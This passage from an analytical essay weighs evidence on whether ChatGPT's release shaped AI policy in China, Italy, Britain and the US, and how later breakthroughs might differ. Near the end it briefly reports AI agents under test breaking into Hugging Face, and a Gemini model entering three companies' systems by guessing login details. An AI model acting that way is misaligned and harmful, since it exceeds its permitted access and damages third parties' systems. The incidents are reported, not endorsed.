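China is the largest country where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, but it is not a clean control because the chatbot was already affecting politics and financial markets there by February 2023. Bloomberg's *China's ChatGPT Stock Frenzy Cools Amid Reported Regulatory Ban* (2023) reports that shares linked to ChatGPT had risen so far that the newspaper Securities Times warned investors on its front page, and that the state-owned China Daily suggested the chatbot could help the US government spread disinformation. On 22 February regulators told Alibaba and Tencent not to offer access to ChatGPT, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review. Two days later science ministry officials promised rules for AI, according to Bloomberg's *China Prepares to Police AI as ChatGPT Frenzy Spreads* (2023).

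Chinese companies also supplied substitutes for ChatGPT, so Chinese regulators had a domestic chatbot industry to regulate. The search company Baidu had been building language models since 2019, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and it showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in a recorded demonstration in mid-March. By 11 April, when the government published its draft measures on generative AI, several other Chinese firms had announced rivals to ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023).

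Classing China as untreated would mean counting its draft rules as what a government does without ChatGPT, and subtracting that from other countries' responses. The releases would then appear to have had almost no effect.

Classing China as fully treated is also problematic, because Chinese officials had already been regulating generated content for years. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) attributes the earlier rules to the Communist Party's worries about who controls what people see online. The news app Toutiao chose stories by algorithm, which threatened the party's ability to set a single narrative, and popular face-swap videos drew attention to deepfakes. Given that history, China might well have written rules for chatbots in 2023 or soon after, even if the first popular chatbot had been Chinese.

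### Governments copied and raced one another

Chinese policymaking was also open to foreign influence. Sheehan describes how academics, journalists and companies in China studied debates abroad, including over New York City's transparency requirements for algorithms, and adapted what they found.

In April 2023 China also influenced the United States. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced a framework for AI law in the same week that China published its draft rules, and Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence* describes the draft as a "wake-up call" for the United States. Schumer had been circulating the framework for months, so the draft can't have inspired it. It may have hastened the announcement, or just given him a good argument for it.

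European regulators also reacted to one another that month. After Italy restricted ChatGPT, Spain's privacy regulator asked for joint European action, according to the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin. On 13 April the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, discussed the Italian order and set up a task force on ChatGPT. A source at one of those regulators told Reuters that member states hoped to align their policies after Italy's move.

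Interference of this kind can bias an estimate either way. In the invented example, if C holds 8 extra hearings because its legislators have read about those in A, its total rises to 32. This raises the synthetic control from 12 to 14 and lowers the estimated effect from 8 to 6, though nothing in A has changed. If C instead holds 8 fewer, to attract companies that want to avoid A's scrutiny, the estimate rises to 10. Both motives were at work in 2023, when privacy regulators followed Italy while France tried to protect its own developers from binding rules, so an analyst can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

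### The Italian ban

Italians lost access to ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023, while people in neighbouring countries kept it. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used the ban to study companies in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), and two other groups used it to study programmers.

| Study | Comparison | Period | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertomeu and colleagues | Italian firms more and less exposed to generative AI, with similar firms elsewhere in Europe | The whole ban | More exposed firms did about 9% worse on the stock market |
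| Kreitmeir and Raschky | Programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and after the ban began | Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers produced more and better work; experienced ones did less routine work |
| *Beyond Code* | 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before the ban, the ban itself and four weeks after | Access raised productivity by 6.4%, knowledge sharing by 9.6% and the learning of new programming languages by 8.4% |

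The two programming studies disagree about beginners, who did better without ChatGPT in one and were more productive with it in the other. *Beyond Code* attributes the difference to the earlier study's short window, because four days can't capture a software project's cycles of design, testing and feedback. But a longer window gives programmers more time to get round the ban and includes more unrelated events that could affect the results. Neither study measures how programmers work without AI, because GitHub Copilot, an assistant built specifically for programming, stayed available in Italy throughout.

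The stock market result is surprisingly large for a four-week ban on ChatGPT. Bertomeu and colleagues also found that the more exposed firms did not recover noticeably in the two months after access returned, and suggest that investors had become less sure about future privacy regulation. If so, part of the 9% reflects investors' reaction to the regulator, and only the rest reflects ChatGPT's value to the firms. They isolate the effect of access better by comparing financial analysts who covered the same Italian companies. Analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than those based elsewhere.

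None of these studies can be turned into a study of policy. Bertomeu and colleagues reasonably treat the ban as an outside event for companies, which had no warning of it. But media coverage of ChatGPT had helped to prompt the ban, as Liguori and Foco noted. A study of policy would be trying to explain responses to the releases, including the ban, so it can't also use the ban as the treatment.

Italian politicians also still knew about ChatGPT during the ban, which probably made them more aware of it. Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini publicly said he hoped the service would soon return, and the notice from the regulator, Garante privacy, listed an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet among the conditions for lifting the ban. We can therefore learn little from the month without access about how Italy would have governed AI if OpenAI had never released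 ChatGPT.

### Other subjects in the same legislatures

Researchers could use a legislature as its own control by comparing its AI bills with its bills on subjects the releases should not have affected, such as privacy, social media and biotechnology. This is called a placebo comparison. The other bills go through the same committees as AI bills and are affected by the same elections. AI bills in Congress rose 35% from 2021 to 2023. If biotechnology bills rose 30% over the same period, most of the increase in AI bills would look like a general rise in lawmaking. If biotechnology bills stayed level, a general rise would be a poor explanation.

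AI may also have affected the other subjects, perhaps by displacing them, as the former congressional staff member's account of stalled privacy and social media bills suggests. Suppose A in the invented example stands for AI hearings, and B and C for hearings on other subjects. If AI displaces 8 of C's hearings, the estimated effect rises from 8 to 10, because the estimate includes C's loss as part of AI's gain.

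AI may also have affected policy in other areas. Digital Policy Alert's *Established EDPB ChatGPT TaskForce regarding potential enforcement actions* files the European task force under data protection, so a researcher who used privacy measures as the placebo would treat a direct response to ChatGPT as unrelated to it. Biotechnology is less closely related to AI, but it is not a safe placebo either, because President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

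Yakura and colleagues' rule against near-synonyms would exclude privacy and social media, and perhaps copyright and competition. Bills on fisheries or veterans' benefits are much less likely to be affected by a chatbot, but they also have less in common with AI bills, so their trends may differ for unrelated reasons. Researchers could reduce the problem by using twenty or more subjects, matching them on several earlier Congresses, and reading the bills to remove any that deal with AI. But reading would not reveal any privacy bills that AI displaced, because they were never introduced.

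Even an imperfect placebo comparison would be useful. If the releases partly affected the other policy areas too, the gap would still show how far AI had moved ahead of them on the agenda, but not whether the releases led the legislature to do more in total.

### What the differences between countries show

Comparisons between exposed countries can still show that the releases did not lead governments to the same kind of rule. The Diplomat's *China Is Blazing a Trail in Regulating Generative AI* (2023) observed that stories of misuse were similar around the world but governments reacted differently. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) contrasts China's licensing of generative AI services with the EU's focus on high-risk systems and a voluntary American framework for red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults). Japan had full access to ChatGPT, but *Linguistic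 Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) found that it still lacked clear rules or policies for generative AI.

China's priorities explain some of this. Its measures focus on controlling content at its source, and *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) connects them with the party's wider effort to control technology that can influence public opinion. The exemption for systems that the public can't use fits a government that feared uncontrolled speech but wanted the industry to grow. The measures also list damage to a person's dignity, honour and reputation as a risk, a category that *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* did not find in the EU or US rules it examined.

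Institutions explain some of the remaining differences. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), China has regulated each generation of the technology as it arrived, through administrative provisions instead of statutes. Its comprehensive AI law has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023 but had not passed by autumn 2026. Much like the United States, China moved faster where an agency could act alone than where it needed a statute. Speed may therefore depend less on how alarmed a government is than on whether it can act without its legislature.

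The differences show that the releases alone did not determine how governments responded, though the releases could still have been necessary for every response. Someone forecasting the form of a government's next AI rule should probably start from its earlier ones. In 2023 this would have worked well for China, which extended its controls on online content, and fairly well for the voluntary American commitments of July. It would have worked less well for the EU, which had built its law around uses of AI and then added requirements for the models themselves.

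## What can evidence from inside a single case show?

Researchers have no untreated country for comparison, but they can still examine how one government reached a decision. Political scientists call this process tracing, which means testing a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence each step would have left. Britain is the best case for this because its government published a plan for AI in March 2023 and by June was doing something rather different. If the releases changed British policy, ministers should have known about them before changing course, and what they wrote afterwards should differ from what they wrote before.

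### Four tests

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) explains four tests that Stephen Van Evera formulated in 1997 and Andrew Bennett later developed. It illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which someone drugs a stable boy, a racehorse disappears, and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head.

- Straw-in-the-wind: the evidence makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. Straker was carrying a bill for expensive women's clothes that his wife knew nothing about, so he may have needed money.
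- Hoop: an explanation must pass this test to survive, but passing doesn't prove it. The suspect Simpson fails, because someone hid the opium in a curry and only Straker's household could have arranged that.
- Smoking-gun: passing confirms an explanation, while failing only weakens it. The same curry confirms that the plot began in Straker's household.
- Doubly decisive: the evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. Single clues this strong are rare. Holmes gets there by combining several, which rule out Simpson and suicide and leave the horse, which had kicked Straker when he tried to injure it.

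What kind of test a clue provides depends on what the investigator assumes. Straker also carried a surgical knife. If no trainer would carry one innocently, the knife is a smoking gun for his plan to harm the horse, but if carrying one is only a little odd, it is a straw in the wind.

In a 2019 addendum, Collier notes that rival explanations don't always exclude one another, a point he takes from the political scientist Sherry Zaks. Usually only one suspect is guilty, but a government can hold a summit for several reasons at once, so evidence for one reason may not weaken the case for the others.

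### Arguing for the case that never happened

Even researchers who trace a decision closely need a counterfactual to show what caused it. In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, Fearon (1991) argues that researchers who can't run experiments have only two ways to test whether one event caused another. They can find real cases where the supposed cause was absent, or they can imagine the original case without it and argue about what would have happened.

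The reason is that the degrees of freedom in an analysis equal the number of cases, minus the number of explanatory variables, minus one. One country and one explanation give −1, and one country with four explanations gives −4. The researcher can't estimate anything without adding cases, real or imagined. Fearon asks researchers who use imagined cases to state the counterfactual openly and defend it, but he doesn't decide whether such cases are a good enough test. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) goes further and argues that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since both depend on their assumptions and on how well they fit the evidence.

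Fearon also asks whether an event's causes include everything it would not have happened without. Rishi Sunak became prime minister in October 2022 because Liz Truss had to resign after 49 days. If Truss had stayed, there might well have been no summit at Bletchley Park. But nobody studying AI policy would list her resignation as a cause of the summit, or expect another prime minister's resignation to lead to another summit. Similarly, a claim that something would not have happened without ChatGPT could be true and still be useless to a forecaster.

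### How Britain changed course

The first British measure aimed at the new models was a taskforce on foundation models. The government announced it in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and defence policy. *How Refreshing?*, an assessment by the defence institute RUSI, dates the update to 13 March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4. The claim that GPT-4's release prompted the taskforce therefore fails a hoop test, because the announcement came first. ChatGPT remains a possible cause, because it had been public for 15 weeks.

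On 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the UK government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It kept to the 2022 plan of leaving AI to existing regulators, without a new law for the time being. In the foreword, technology secretary Michelle Donelan observed that using a chatbot to summarise an article carries very different risks from using it for medical advice, and treated this as a reason to regulate uses instead of the technology. So the government knew about the new models and saw no need to change its plan.

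Two press releases about the taskforce show what happened next. The first, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published on 24 April, promised money for infrastructure and for public services that would use foundation models. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capabilities and economic growth, and expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They also hoped to make Britain a "global standard bearer for AI safety", but most of the text was about adoption.

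The second announcement, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, followed on 18 June. It concerned the same taskforce and the same £100 million, but a key focus was now safety research ahead of a global summit. AI companies had agreed to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models. The taskforce's new chair, Ian Hogarth, had signed the pause letter and written publicly about slowing the race to build more general AI.

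On 24 May, between the two press releases, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that they told him Britain could lead an international summit. The statement on extinction came out six days later, and Sunak announced the summit in June.

Ministers renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, according to a statement published by UK Parliament. In late October Sunak announced that it would become the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body that tests advanced models. The UK government promised it priority access to a new supercomputer, according to *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

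Domestic regulation hardly changed. Just before the summit, Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework" but that Britain would not rush to regulate. In February 2024 ministers accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems. But they kept existing regulators in charge and gave their response the same title as the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

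The change to be explained is therefore fairly narrow. Within eight weeks, the government made safety the main purpose of a taskforce it had set up mostly for growth, and decided to host a summit on safety, but it did not change British companies' legal obligations.

Cheung (2025) studied this episode in *Generative AI, generating crisis* and found that policymakers changed Britain's approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. In Cheung's account, the ChatGPT and GPT-4 releases led to that sense of crisis by spurring widespread concern about existential threats. The two press releases fit this well, since the money stayed the same while its stated purpose changed. But Cheung uses a kind of policy analysis that emphasises ideas, and someone who looks for the influence of ideas is likely to find it. "Governance approach" is also too broad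 a term for what changed if it includes the white paper's rules, which survived.

### Four explanations for the change

Sunak's personal interest is the first alternative explanation to the releases. He had many connections in Silicon Valley, and the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* describes the summit as a risk he took without being sure of concrete results. But if his interest had been enough by itself to produce the change, it should have shown in the white paper, which his government published five months after he took office. It didn't, so this explanation fails the hoop test, unless he was still waiting for the right moment.

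Sunak's interest may still have been necessary for the British summit, since another prime minister might have left it to someone else. But governments did not need him to start talking about the new models. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* lists the G7's Hiroshima process and work by the OECD, alongside the summit, among the first international initiatives on generative AI.

Ambition after Brexit explains the form of the response better than its timing. Ministers had wanted Britain to lead on AI since at least 2017, and a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit in London in 2018. Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) described the Bletchley summit as an effort to put Britain at the forefront of work on AI's dangers. This explanation easily passes the hoop test, because the ambition came before the summit. But the government was just as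 ambitious in April, when it mainly wanted British models and growth. Since that ambition stayed the same from April to June, it alone can't explain what changed between those months, although it can explain why ministers answered a new worry with a summit.

Scientists' warnings fit the dates better. The pause letter came out on the same day as the white paper, too late to affect it. Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction followed in May. *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, the response to the white paper from the CLTR, a British think tank, lists heightened concern about "societal-scale risks" among the major developments since March. But similar warnings in earlier years had not led Britain to create a safety institute. Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that AI could end the human race, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the United Nations in 2019 about "pink-eyed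 terminators sent back from the future".

The releases could explain why the warnings had more effect in 2023. Because the pause letter was a response to GPT-4, it was partly a mediator of that release's effect, which fits Cheung's account. If so, treating the warnings and the releases as competing causes is the mistake that Zaks identified. The warnings are a separate cause only if the scientists would have spoken out as loudly in 2023 without either release.

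The releases pass the obvious hoop tests, because they came before the summit and ministers named ChatGPT in the April press release. A smoking gun would be a note in which an official proposes the summit because of what ChatGPT or GPT-4 could do. The closest public evidence is the AI Safety Institute's mandate, "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances". Officials who wrote that had probably just been surprised, but the phrase would also suit any body that monitors a fast-moving technology, so it is only a straw in the wind.

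A study of Britain alone still has to meet Fearon's demand by saying what the country would have done in 2023 without the releases. The best guide is what it did in the years before. From 2016 to 2022, British committees and ministers mostly discussed bias, privacy and growth, and left catastrophic risks to a section at the end of the 2021 AI strategy. Without the releases, a white paper much like the real one would very likely still have appeared, since its outline dates from July 2022. A summit on the safety of the most powerful models seems unlikely that year. This argument is weaker if another company might soon have released a similar chatbot, because OpenAI's releases would then have brought the change forward by perhaps a few months.

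### Putting numbers on the evidence

Collier warns against taking the four tests too rigidly, and his addendum recommends newer work that replaces them with probabilities. Let H be the claim that Britain would not have turned to AI safety in 2023 without the releases, and N the claim that it would have done so anyway. H and N exclude each other even if the change had several causes. For a piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

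$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid N)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, meaning how much more likely H seemed than N before anyone looked at E. The second is the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more expected E is under H than under N. The left side is the posterior odds, meaning the odds after taking E into account. A hoop test looks for evidence that is almost certain to appear if H is true, so not finding it all but rules out H. Smoking-gun evidence would almost never appear if N were true.

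The evidence has to be more than the change itself, because H and N both accept that Britain changed course in 2023. Its date is more informative. The following numbers are all illustrative. If the change was coming that year anyway, and any week was equally likely, the chance that it would fall in the eight weeks from 24 April to 18 June is 8/52, or about 15%. If the releases were necessary, a date soon after GPT-4 is more likely, say 45%. Someone who starts with even odds then gets

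$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = 1 \times \frac{0.45}{0.15} = 3,$$

which is a probability of 75% that the releases were necessary.

The 15% could be too high or too low. Governments rarely revise a plan within three months of publishing it, so a change that soon after the white paper would be surprising without some outside cause. That would support a figure nearer 5%. But because of the white paper, ministers and officials were already spending a lot of time on AI that spring, which makes a new initiative more likely and would support 30% or even 45%. The table keeps P(E | H) at 45% and shows the probability of H given E.

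| Assumed P(E \| N) | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| 15% | 43% | 75% | 92% |
| 30% | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 45% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

In the bottom row, the date is equally likely under both claims, so it doesn't favor either. Across the table, the same facts give answers from 20% to 97%. The calculation shows that the two sides disagree about how likely Sunak's government was to change course that spring without a shock, but it can't settle the argument.

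An analyst can easily count the same evidence twice. Once ministers had decided to host a safety summit, they were likely to want a taskforce that worked on safety, so Hogarth's appointment adds little to the summit announcement as evidence. Treating the two as independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, which is too high.

### The making of the US executive order

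At least three things besides the releases could have led to President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. Federal agencies had been working on AI for years and had produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework. Congress was not close to passing a law, so the president had to rely on his existing powers. The administration also wanted to lead internationally and was reluctant to let Britain take over that role, as Bloomberg News reported from Bletchley.

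Rivalry with Britain explains the order's timing well. Biden signed it two days before the summit. On the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US safety institute in a speech in London, where she called for action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks, according to Quartz. Rivalry explains the 63-page order as a whole less convincingly. The White House had said in July that an order was coming, and much of the text covered subjects such as privacy, civil rights and jobs. But Sunak had announced his summit in June, so the dates don't rule out rivalry as a motive.

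As with the EU AI Act, it helps to consider the order's parts separately. The sections on civil rights and privacy continue the themes of the Blueprint, which predates ChatGPT. They would be about equally likely with or without the releases, so they are little evidence either way about whether the releases influenced the order. The order also required developers to report on training runs and safety tests for systems more advanced than any that then existed. This requirement is harder to explain as a continuation of earlier work, because the Blueprint was a set of non-binding principles.

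Suppose, again for illustration, that such a rule had a 60% chance of appearing if the releases mattered to the order and a 10% chance if they didn't. Starting from even odds, the rule's appearance would raise the odds that the releases mattered to 6 to 1, or 86%. But US officials already connected computing power with national security before ChatGPT, having restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. Someone who thinks this was leading towards reporting rules might raise the 10% to 30%, which would lower the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. Finding a White House memo from before November 2022 that proposed such rules would do more to settle the question than adjusting these percentages.

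### From one decision to many

The British evidence supports the claim that the releases influenced the decisions to refocus the taskforce and hold the summit. There is also evidence, though thinner, that they influenced the American reporting rules. In both countries, the releases combined with older ambitions and the influence of particular people in office, and process tracing can't quantify how much each factor contributed.

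Evidence from a single case also can't show the average effect of the releases on governments. Suppose the releases changed what 3 out of 20 governments did. A researcher who studies only Britain, because it looks like the clearest case, will find an effect, and would find the same if the releases had changed what all 20 did. To estimate the average, researchers would have to choose governments without regard to how they reacted, and trace the decisions of those that did nothing as carefully as the decisions of those that acted.

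Correctly explaining why a government reacted to one AI advance may not be enough to predict how it will react to later ones. In 2025 the British government, along with the United States, refused to sign the statement from the AI summit in Paris. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) describes this as part of a shift away from AI safety and towards the priorities of a new American administration. Models kept improving, and Britain's safety institute kept testing them. A forecaster who had correctly identified why Britain changed course in 2023, and expected further advances to push it the same way, would have been wrong within two years.

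## Which conditions of 2023 might a future breakthrough lack?

A finding has external validity if it holds outside the case researchers studied. Confounders and counterfactuals bear on internal validity, which is whether the releases caused what followed in 2023. A researcher could establish what the releases caused and still not know what the next breakthrough will cause.

A scope condition is a circumstance that must hold for a finding to apply elsewhere. In the storm example, suppose darkness really did cause 6 extra burglaries a month. If the residents then fit alarms, a second storm might cause only 1. The first finding would still be true, but only of towns without alarms. A difference between two events limits a finding only if it affects the outcome. For example, Britain crowned a king in May 2023 and probably won't during the next breakthrough, but this doesn't matter because nobody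 thinks the coronation influenced AI policy.

Eight conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 256 ways. At best, 2023 shows the effect of a breakthrough under one of those combinations, so it can't show how the effect would differ if a condition changed. A forecaster has to get that from later evidence or from argument.

### First exposure to capable AI

Most politicians and voters had never used a capable language model in November 2022, but three years later most Americans had. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports that chatbot use has kept growing but that views of AI lean negative. According to Gallup (2026), attitudes improved for two years, then cooled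 in 2026, especially among young adults.

A chatbot alone will no longer surprise most people. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, an essay from early 2025, Leicht goes further and suspects that the biggest political change comes the first time a policymaker asks staff what they think about AI. By the next alarm, politicians have already taken positions and policy drafts exist. He compares this with the Maginot Line, the French fortifications of the 1930s. German rearmament alarmed France, but France responded by preparing for the previous war, and the German army went around the line in 1940.

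Leicht suspects this but has no data for it. Some positions have proved less fixed than he expected. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes talks on an AI safety bill between the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. The talks took place in September 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, even though the Republicans' own president opposed regulation.

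### A product anyone could try

The public may not be able to use a future breakthrough directly. Anyone could open ChatGPT and form an opinion of it, whereas text-davinci-003, a nearly equal model for developers, drew little notice in the same week of 2022. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that developers will use their most advanced systems internally first, above all to automate AI research. A company that does this well gains a lead, and it might then release less to outsiders to keep that lead. Some systems might never be released. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Mythos only to selected organisations was a partial step in that direction.

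After a public release, officials can learn from users' complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and rivals' scrutiny. A system used only inside a company produces none of these, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let regulators demand a company's code, data and models, but they would first need to know which company to ask.

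Some laws cover AI systems that companies use internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, although Kwon and Casper point out that neither defines how "extensively" a company must use a system before the duty applies. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public release. But only a few officials see a confidential summary, so newspapers and voters can't react to it, and a legislature under no public pressure may do little with it.

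Developments inside a lab can still become public without a launch. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. LaCasse, citing the news site Semafor, reports that the resignation was the main motive for the senators' bill. Politicians can therefore react to a breakthrough they have never seen, but the timing will depend on when a test goes wrong or an employee leaves. Researchers would then have no launch date to use as the dividing line in a before-and-after comparison.

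### Few rules and agencies

When ChatGPT appeared, no government had an office for testing advanced models. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues listed safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Japan and France, as well as the EU's AI Office.

The AI Office, which has about 125 staff, gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Uuk, it can demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Models already on sale before August 2025, however, have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

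The Office used its powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

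An agency that already has legal powers can act without a new law, so the first response to a breakthrough should come sooner than in 2023. The same agency may also make new laws less likely. After the incidents of 2026, a European Commission spokesman called the existing rules "fully fit for purpose" (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). No official could have said that about general-purpose AI in early 2023. An analyst who counts only new rules would record a small reaction even if the EU's AI Office fined a developer heavily.

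### Weak party alignment

Jacobson and colleagues argue that American parties did not divide over AI early on because politicians had no party line to follow and supporters of a bill could choose the policy field in which to present it. For example, a rule on algorithms in insurance pricing is less likely to start a partisan fight than one on algorithms in policing. Choosing the field this way, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping", gets harder as lobbying becomes coordinated, AI becomes tied to subjects that one party regards as its own, and proposals move from study groups to binding duties. Their case studies end in 2022, so they explain the early agreement better than they explain later events.

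The parties' voters still agree more than this account would suggest. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults from late September 2026, 64% said that AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, a gap of 22 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About four months earlier, YouGov (2026) had found 71% and 66%, a gap of 5 points. The election campaign may have widened the gap, but the two pollsters used different questions and samples, so the change could be smaller than it looks.

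In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. On AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The clearest division is between voters and the president. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears losing ground to China, and that 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. In 2023 the president was willing to sign an order without waiting for Congress. When the president is unwilling, supporters of government action have to go through Congress, which is slower.

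### Little organised opposition

Companies lobbied against particular rules in 2023, but opponents of AI regulation had no election funds comparable to those of 2026. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argues that safety advocates helped to create their own opposition by using the attention after ChatGPT to seek rules for dangers that had mostly not yet appeared. Such rules bring paperwork and delay immediately, while their benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. Warnings that don't come true quickly also discredit the people who gave them. For example, some officials came to see AI's role in making biological weapons as more urgent than the evidence then justified, and advocates lost credibility when tests showed modest abilities.

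Leicht's main example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that failed in 2024. Its critics mostly kept opposing it even after its sponsors made real concessions. He predicted that the critics would be more effective next time, because they already knew one another and knew which arguments worked.

The midterm elections of November 2026 bear out part of that. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures for the two main funds:

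| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

The success rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory came in June, when it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. Bores lost his primary despite $15 million from Public First. The victory also lost Leading the Future a planned second donation of $25 million, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped after employees protested. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) adds that the industry's spending made AI a more visible issue for voters, which the industry probably did not intend.

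California is the best evidence against Leicht's forecast. A year after SB 1047 failed, the state enacted SB 53, and in 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more safety laws. One provides for independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and the other for a register of AI auditors. Neither contains SB 1047's "kill switch" requirement, so the opposition may have weakened the laws, but it didn't stop them. The same opposition should delay federal law more than Californian law, because a bill in Congress needs the approval of both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature.

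### Governments open to international coordination

In November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley. By 2026 the United States was resisting a global agreement, and its export controls had interfered with other governments' access to American models. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Mythos and that an EU official admitted such a delay could happen again.

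Some governments are still seeking an international agreement on AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The EU is working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. But the president still conducts American foreign policy, so a new Congress can help only indirectly. A breakthrough in the next two years would probably lead to statements from groups of like-minded countries rather than another declaration signed by the United States.

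### Little visible harm

ChatGPT's release did no obvious damage, so politicians in 2023 were mostly reacting to what AI might do. In 2026, they had actual incidents to react to. More than 700 agents took part in the attack in the Hugging Face case. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

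Visible harm should make a reaction larger, and some evidence suggests it does. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack as his subcommittee planned an investigation, according to LaCasse. The reaction is also likely to focus on the harm itself. An attack by agents leads to questions about testing and computer security, whereas a breakthrough in chemistry might need rules on something else.

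In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht gives two reasons why harm might not produce a reaction. The first is that near-misses rarely become national news. For example, a supplier that refuses an AI agent's order for a pathogen prevents a disaster without making headlines. The second is that people may not recognise AI as the cause. A cyberattack that used AI can look like any other, and if investigators find the connection a year later, legislators will have already turned to other issues.

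The Hugging Face attack avoided both problems because it reached a real company and OpenAI identified its own agents, but an attack by anonymous criminals might not. Even when companies cooperate, officials have incomplete information. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the European commissioner Henna Virkkunen said Brussels had received incident reports but lacked an overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press.

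### Months between one advance and the next

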